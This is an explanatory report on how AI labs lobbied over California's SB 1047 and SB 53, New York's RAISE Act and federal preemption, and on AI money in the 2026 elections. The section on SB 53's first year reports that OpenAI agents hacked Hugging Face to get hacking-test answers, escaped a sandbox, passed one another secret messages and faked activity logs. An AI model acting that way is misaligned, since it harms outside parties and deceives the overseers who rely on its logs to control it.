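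Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, although Kwon did object to California's attorney general and a state board overseeing protocols about weapons. He objected because they were state bodies, and he did not suggest any change to the duties themselves. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and noted that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress to pass one.

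He also dismissed the warning that companies would leave as a "tired argument", because the bill would cover companies that sold to Californians, wherever they were headquartered (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). To avoid the bill's requirements, a lab would have to give up its customers in the most populous US state.

OpenAI supported some state regulation. That month it backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. This was consistent with Kwon's letter, which had named deepfakes as a proper subject for states, although a labelling rule would also have affected products far outside California. Kwon didn't say whether OpenAI would accept SB 1047's duties in a federal law, which makes it harder to judge how much of the company's objection was about jurisdiction.

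### Investors, Meta and Musk

Andreessen Horowitz claimed in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment in small businesses. Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 start-ups, which argued that responsibility should lie with people who misuse AI rather than those who develop it. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener responded with a public letter accusing both firms of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

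Some claims about the bill were false. It gave no agency the power to lower the $100 million threshold, so a start-up training smaller models could not be covered later without a new law. Its shutdown rule did not ban open models, because it applied only to copies under the developer's control. Meta had a better argument, that the bill could hold a developer partly responsible for a catastrophe even if strangers had removed the safeguards from its open model. Safety advocates saw this liability as a reason to support the bill. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation. He called the text "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

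Elon Musk broke with most of the industry on 26 August by saying that California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. The law might well have covered the models his company xAI was building, so he was accepting some burden on his own business. It would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

### Staff who disagreed with their employers

In June 2024, before OpenAI or Anthropic had written its letter on the bill, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures are not enough to overcome those incentives. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. A few weeks earlier, the news site Vox had reported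 that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

The Assembly committee quoted the letter at the top of its June analysis of SB 1047, though the letter was not about the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that legislators widened the bill's whistleblower protections on the committee's recommendation, shortly after the letter appeared. Existing law mainly protected employees who reported a violation of state law, so an engineer who thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have no violation to report. The August text covered that engineer, but Anthropic's version would have done so only if the employer had also broken its own protocol or lied about it. Anthropic feared that employees would leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.

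In August two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticized the company's opposition to the bill in a letter described in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They contrasted that opposition with Altman's repeated calls for regulation. On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons.

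Three of the four companies opposed the bill, and the fourth had declined to endorse it. The signatories were a tiny share of the companies' workforces, and people who had already left risked less by signing, so their views may not represent most staff. But their signatures show that a company's official position can hide serious disagreement, and that advocates may find firmer support among its engineers than from its chief executive.

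### The veto

*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. The Senate then approved the amended text 29 to 9, according to the same office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Even with the amendments, the bill drew more opposition in the Senate than it had in May, when only one senator voted against it.

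Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he credited the bill with drawing attention to the threats from AI. But he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He also feared that it would hold back innovation.

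Judging AI systems by their use, as the EU first tried to do, works badly for general-purpose models. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also by thezvi, argues that a state cannot let companies build dangerous systems and then rely on telling people how to use them. Newsom's complaints also conflicted with each other. If small models were as dangerous as large ones, the bill would need to cover more companies, including the start-ups that its opponents said they wanted to protect.

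Wiener made a similar point in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He said the governor had complained both that the bill did not go far enough and that it went too far. Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom set up an expert working group, whose report led in 2025 to SB 53, a narrower law that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as focused on transparency.

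### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or give it its best chance?

Critics of Anthropic can point out that the June text allowed a careless company to be fined before anyone was hurt, while the August text usually did not. Penalties imposed after harm also deter the worst disasters least, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a lab worth $20 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 4% of their losses, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Without the division, California would also have no dedicated office of people who understood frontier models. In return, Wiener got a letter so hedged that Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

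Anthropic's defenders can answer that some of the deleted clauses, especially the pricing rule, were plainly unhelpful, and that the fines were modest, since a leading lab could afford to pay $10 million, or ten per cent, on a $100 million project. The attorney general could still seek a court order before harm occurred, and the public would have seen every developer's protocol. Thezvi regretted losing the early penalties and the division, but called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". A frontier lab had also told the governor that the bill was workable, which made it harder for the rest of the industry to claim otherwise.

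The complaint about timing is only partly fair. Anthropic set out its terms two months after the Senate had passed the bill, when Wiener needed the approval of Wicks's committee and could not easily refuse. But it gave Newsom its verdict 39 days before the veto, early enough to influence him. The complaint that Anthropic's support was weak is fairer, because Amodei could have criticised the cloud checks and still asked Newsom to sign the bill.

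By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this case is clearer than OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. Anthropic stated what it wanted, the bill changed in that direction, and the bill's author confirmed the connection. It is still disputed whether the public interest required a new agency and fines before any harm occurred. If Anthropic was right that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, removing those powers was sensible and doesn't count as capture.

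The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings would be an account from Wicks or her staff of what the Appropriations Committee would have done with the July text. If the committee was ready to block it, the amendments saved the bill, but if the votes were already there, Wiener gave up enforcement powers for very little. The Senate figures don't settle the question, because opponents lobbied much harder over the summer, and the bill might have lost even more votes without the amendments.

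Records of Newsom's meetings and correspondence could show whether a full endorsement from Anthropic would have mattered. His stated objection was to the size threshold, which Anthropic had supported, so no amendment in its letter would have addressed it. If that was his real reason, he would probably have vetoed the bill even with Anthropic's endorsement. If he was mainly worried about losing AI companies, a clear request to sign from one of the best known might have influenced him. Records of what Anthropic's lobbyists told his office in private between 21 August and the veto would also help.

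Whether the amendments made the bill less protective depends on how companies behave under similar laws. If labs follow the plans they publish, and courts act quickly when they don't, removing the fines mattered little. If a lab ignored its plan for months without penalty and changed course only after an accident, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

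## The 2025 transparency laws in California and New York

The working group that Newsom set up after his veto published its final report in June 2025. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage the risks of their most advanced models and the state would check what they said. Wiener rewrote one of his pending bills, SB 53, to fit the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill, which the Center's lobbying arm had sponsored.

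### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Its strictest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, when they would add safeguards and how they protect their models from theft. According to the official digest posted by the news organisation CalMatters, the framework must also describe how they take account of national and international standards. Each company decides what its framework contains and can rewrite it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

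Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

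A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Catastrophes that have already happened count as incidents. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This last category became important in 2026.

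The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a framework, ignoring it or lying about it. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed fines at least ten times as large.

Staff who report a catastrophic danger can sue an employer that punishes them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Everyone else must rely on the older laws that SB 1047 would have extended.

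### What Anthropic had asked for in 2024

Much of SB 53 resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024. The reporting deadline is 15 days, as Anthropic had asked, and companies publish redacted documents. The bill creates no new agency for frontier models, and it has no uniform pricing rule or identity checks on cloud customers. The state can punish a company before any harm occurs, but mainly for lacking a framework, violating its own framework or making a false statement. These grounds are close to the ones Anthropic wanted.

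SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's proposal on liability after a catastrophe. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that the law "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 gives them less help than Anthropic proposed.

SB 53 also doesn't require a shutdown switch or let any official stop a release. A July 2025 version would have made large developers hire outside auditors from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in early September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, links the bill's weakening to industry lobbying.

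The letter and the law match well, but Anthropic does not deserve all the credit because several others wanted the same things. Newsom had shown that he would veto a stronger bill, his working group favoured transparency, and Politico's headline on the September amendments mentioned "apparent input from OpenAI".

### Who supported SB 53

On 8 September 2025, three days after those amendments and in the last week of the legislative session, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the bill would make companies disclose how they measure catastrophic risks. "This is something that Anthropic actually already does," he said. He thought the law could go further. He also thought that if Anthropic could test its models while growing quickly, other large companies could too.

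Amodei also said that SB 1047 had relied on "precise tests" that would soon have become outdated. This description is harsh, because the bill let each developer write its own protocol, although a state board could have set binding rules for the auditors.

On 12 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it would have had few if any new duties. The letter did not name SB 53, but the final law grants a small part of the request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a comparable federal rule in place of its own incident reports.

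Meta called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. Google belonged to both, so it was represented in the opposition without having to oppose the bill under its own name.

Anthropic's endorsement required little of its own staff, but it annoyed the White House. In October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". SB 53 is a poor example of such a strategy, because it largely exempts start-ups, and the rivals that would have to catch up with Anthropic were mostly larger companies.

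### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill went further because it "would bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

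Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill until December and then negotiated. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. The text Hochul signed on 19 December still had the old thresholds (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The agreed changes became law on 27 March 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
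|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
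| Dedicated state office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force from | January 2026 | – | January 2027 |

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that California's wording replaced much of the bill but that several important provisions survived. The new office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without new legislation.

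Anthropic took no official position on the bill in June 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the transparency rules but complained that the definitions were too broad and that the fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, replied that the concern about smaller companies was mistaken because he had designed the bill to exclude them. He was right about the threshold, because a company that has spent $100 million on computing is not small in any ordinary sense.

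OpenAI, Google and Meta did not comment when the bill passed. Meta had helped found the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that later paid for advertisements against it. By December, the release ban was gone and the fines had fallen by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Hochul's version and also called for a federal law, but Google and Meta did not join them. Alex Bores, the bill's author in the Assembly, soon faced a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president.

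The final Act still contained a specialised state office and a 72-hour deadline, both of which Anthropic had resisted in California in 2024. Either the company had become more comfortable with them, or it found them tolerable once nobody could block a release.

### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

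The labs had disagreed about the moratorium. Amodei called it "far too blunt" in *The New York Times*, while the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing senators to pass it. In March, OpenAI had suggested its own version of preemption to the White House, in which companies would get relief from state laws in return for voluntarily sharing models with federal testers.

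After Republican leaders failed to revive the moratorium in the autumn, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes an earlier draft that described SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", but the final order singled out a Colorado law on discrimination instead.

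An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the order did not deter states from legislating.

### Federal bills in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll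 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Republican Scott Franklin. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

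In September Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for outside assessment. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

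Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This would be close to the licensing power Altman requested in 2023. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the senators had published no text, that they disagreed about who should test the models, and that the draft would override state laws.

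Labs have said "we prefer a federal standard" since at least 2024, but for most of that time the phrase did not refer to a specific, enforceable standard. OpenAI's 2025 proposal was voluntary. Anthropic came closer that July, when it published an outline for a national transparency law that would make it illegal for a lab to lie about following its framework, but no bill in Congress contained it. OpenAI's support for audits in the FRONTIER Act is the clearest exception, though it supports only parts of the bill. Preemption also makes the bill more attractive to a company that has to deal with three state laws.

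Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, under SB 53, California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's own suspicions to learn of violations. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from adding to it, the labs would get their single standard and advocates would lose the chance to fix this weakness.

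Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in any law that holds companies to their own documents, because a vaguely worded framework is harder to break.

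A more serious test of SB 53 followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a hacking test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

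KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the incident fell outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is solid, but the second is more doubtful, because the exclusion in the deception clause covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. Wiener's office had said in 2025 that the clause would cover a model caught lying about its controls "during routine testing". Later in August, after the official had given the state's view, the AI evaluation non-profit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

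Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's August text counted a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if this increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether the bill's outside audits would have prevented the escape.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now says that SB 53 should be stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who worked on the guide, has since moved to Anthropic. Another contributor is now at OpenAI, and a third is at the Office of Emergency Services, which needs people who understand incident reports.

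### Do labs support only what they already do?

Critics can argue that the labs have consistently favoured weaker bills. Anthropic gave SB 1047 a hedged letter and criticised the RAISE Act while it included a release ban, but endorsed SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, neither of which lets anyone stop a release. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and warmed to New York's law once Hochul had cut it back. Edwards (2025) wrote in *California's newly signed AI law* that SB 53 gave large technology companies exactly what they wanted. The law's supporters don't really deny that it overlaps with the companies' own commitments. Wiener's office says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says much of it covers practices that major companies already claim to follow.

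Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what it would do if a bill threatened its plans. Its quarrel with the White House makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

The best argument for the law, despite these weaknesses, is that it binds companies that lag on transparency. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. These releases broke only a promise or a custom, but a large developer that did the same in California today would be breaking the law. Stuart Russell supported SB 53 on the grounds that AI companies had "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops, and by that standard any binding rule was progress.

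The claim that such laws prevent backsliding is weaker. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 allows this, as long as the company publishes the change to its framework and explains it. The law does prevent a lab from dropping its framework altogether or changing it in secret, which is useful but much less than "stop backsliding" suggests.

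It's too early to say whether states will strengthen these laws. Wiener said early in 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that by December a new bill, the Assure Act, proposed placing outside auditors in major AI companies and extending the rules to more companies. The hack has helped the case for these changes more than any endorsement did. But New York's law became weaker between the vote and the final text, and a federal law could stop states from going further.

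Audits are also a better test of the labs than transparency was. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, but only for an 18-day period that began after the company first noticed irregular activity, and METR agreed not to examine the security failures or how well OpenAI responded. An auditor with legal powers would not have to accept those terms, so a lab that supports in detail a law granting those powers would be giving up control it has so far kept.

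## Lab money in the 2026 US elections

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. A network of super PACs that OpenAI's president helped fund spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and a network with ties to Anthropic spent about $15 million to elect him. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates.) Until then, lab leaders had helped or hindered safety advocates mainly through testimony, letters and proposed amendments, but now their money could also affect who writes the laws.

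### Two networks

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, and it has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its main donors, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The combined $75 million is about half of the $140 million that the network said it had raised by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to Stan's *What AI companies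 want for their midterm millions* (2026).

Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stronger safeguards, is on the other side. Its allied super PACs include Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. The group said it had raised $80 million as of the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As a non-profit it does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift in February. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

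The two networks disagree less about policy than one might expect from their advertising budgets. A news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, notes that both accept some guardrails and agree on protecting children online. They disagree most clearly about federal pre-emption of state laws. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it praised Public First Action for opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026).

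Meta and Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had an interest in the elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) notes that Meta was funding super PACs on AI policy in Texas and California, and that both companies were backing another super PAC for California's legislative races.

### Company money and personal money

Brockman and his wife gave as individuals, so their donation did not commit OpenAI to anything. In September 2026 the company backed mandatory outside audits in a federal bill while Brockman, its president, was still one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wanted light regulation. The two positions are compatible, since Leading the Future also says it supports federal regulation, but an advocate would want to know which one OpenAI would defend if Congress had to choose between them.

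According to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but pulled out, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI employees. The money would have gone to a group that opposed many of the laws safety advocates wanted.

Most of the known money at Anthropic came from the company. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to a pro-regulation super PAC in July. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). A spokesman for the group said the first gift was for educating the public about AI policy. Amodei's personal gift was for elections, since super PACs exist to spend money on them.

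How much the condition matters depends on what Public First Action would have done without the gift. If it had already planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's $20 million could pay for that instead and free the same amount for campaigns. If it had planned no such programme, the gift would add nothing to its election budget. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without seeing the group's accounts and donor list. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* complained early in the campaign that nobody had disclosed where Public First's election money came from.

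The Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, a study Campaign Legal Center published in September 2026, finds that AI companies and a handful of executives and investors on both sides together gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits ahead of the elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, across 68 seats. Some of the rest was unspent, and some went to non-profits that also do other work.

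The Center campaigns for limits on political money, and it objects to Anthropic's gifts as well as Brockman's. It argues that a few rich donors drown out everyone else, whatever policies the donors want. Safety advocates who accept such money can answer this objection only if they think the danger from AI is urgent enough to justify using a system they might otherwise want to abolish.

### The New York primary

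New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary effectively chose the next member of Congress. Bores's main opponent was Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is 42% of what they spent on primaries nationwide. Another super PAC, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by the eve of the vote. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

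Much of the advertising that AI money paid for in 2026 had little to do with AI. News Times (2026) reported that both networks ran advertisements with generic text under nondescript names. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one pro-industry advertisement in Texas never mentioned AI. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration enforcement. Bores says he left because of that work, and Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, backed Leading the Future. Votes against Bores because of Palantir therefore did not show opposition to the RAISE Act.

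Bores finished second, although his side spent nearly twice as much as the $8 million spent against him. His loss doesn't show that the spending against him worked. Lasher would have been a strong opponent anyway, because he had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had Nadler's support. Public First Action's organisers also told Axios that a backlash against industry spending in races like his had caused a surge in their fundraising, so the attacks may have brought in more money for Bores than Leading the Future spent on them. Polls taken before and after the main advertising might help separate these effects.

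The donors may have aimed to deter other politicians as well as to win the seat. Sledge describes how AI donors borrowed the cryptocurrency industry's model of building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Whoever wins in Manhattan, the spending has worked if other politicians conclude that writing an AI law will bring millions of dollars in attacks.

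There is some evidence against this. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so he evidently did not consider the subject too risky. The day after the vote, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who wanted safety rules were "far from silenced". Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though a losing candidate has reason to see it that way. None of this can rule out deterrence, because legislators who decide not to introduce a bill rarely tell anyone.

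### The November results

After the New York primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

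The table shows seven competitive races in which at least one network took a side. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and include some spending on the candidates' primaries.

| Race | What the networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre super PAC spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
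| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future spent $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First spent $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
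| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. Republicans lost six of the seven races, whichever network was involved, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. In Florida, the only race where the networks backed opposing candidates, the safety side supported the Republican and lost.

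Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which fairly describes South Carolina. The Democrat there, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". But Public First's own record was not much better than the industry's, and voters angry about data centres are not necessarily worried about catastrophic risk.

Either network could report a much higher success rate by counting safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, did this when it boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Legislators who fear such networks because of their win rates are therefore partly reacting to the networks' skill at picking likely winners. Altman had already said in October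 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Lobbying grew too

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million over the same period. The two companies spent a record $3.17 million combined in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million of that, which leaves almost $2 million for Anthropic.

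*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO's count shows the same trend as the earlier reports but seems to be broader, because it implies about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, while the earlier reports imply no more than about $5.1 million.

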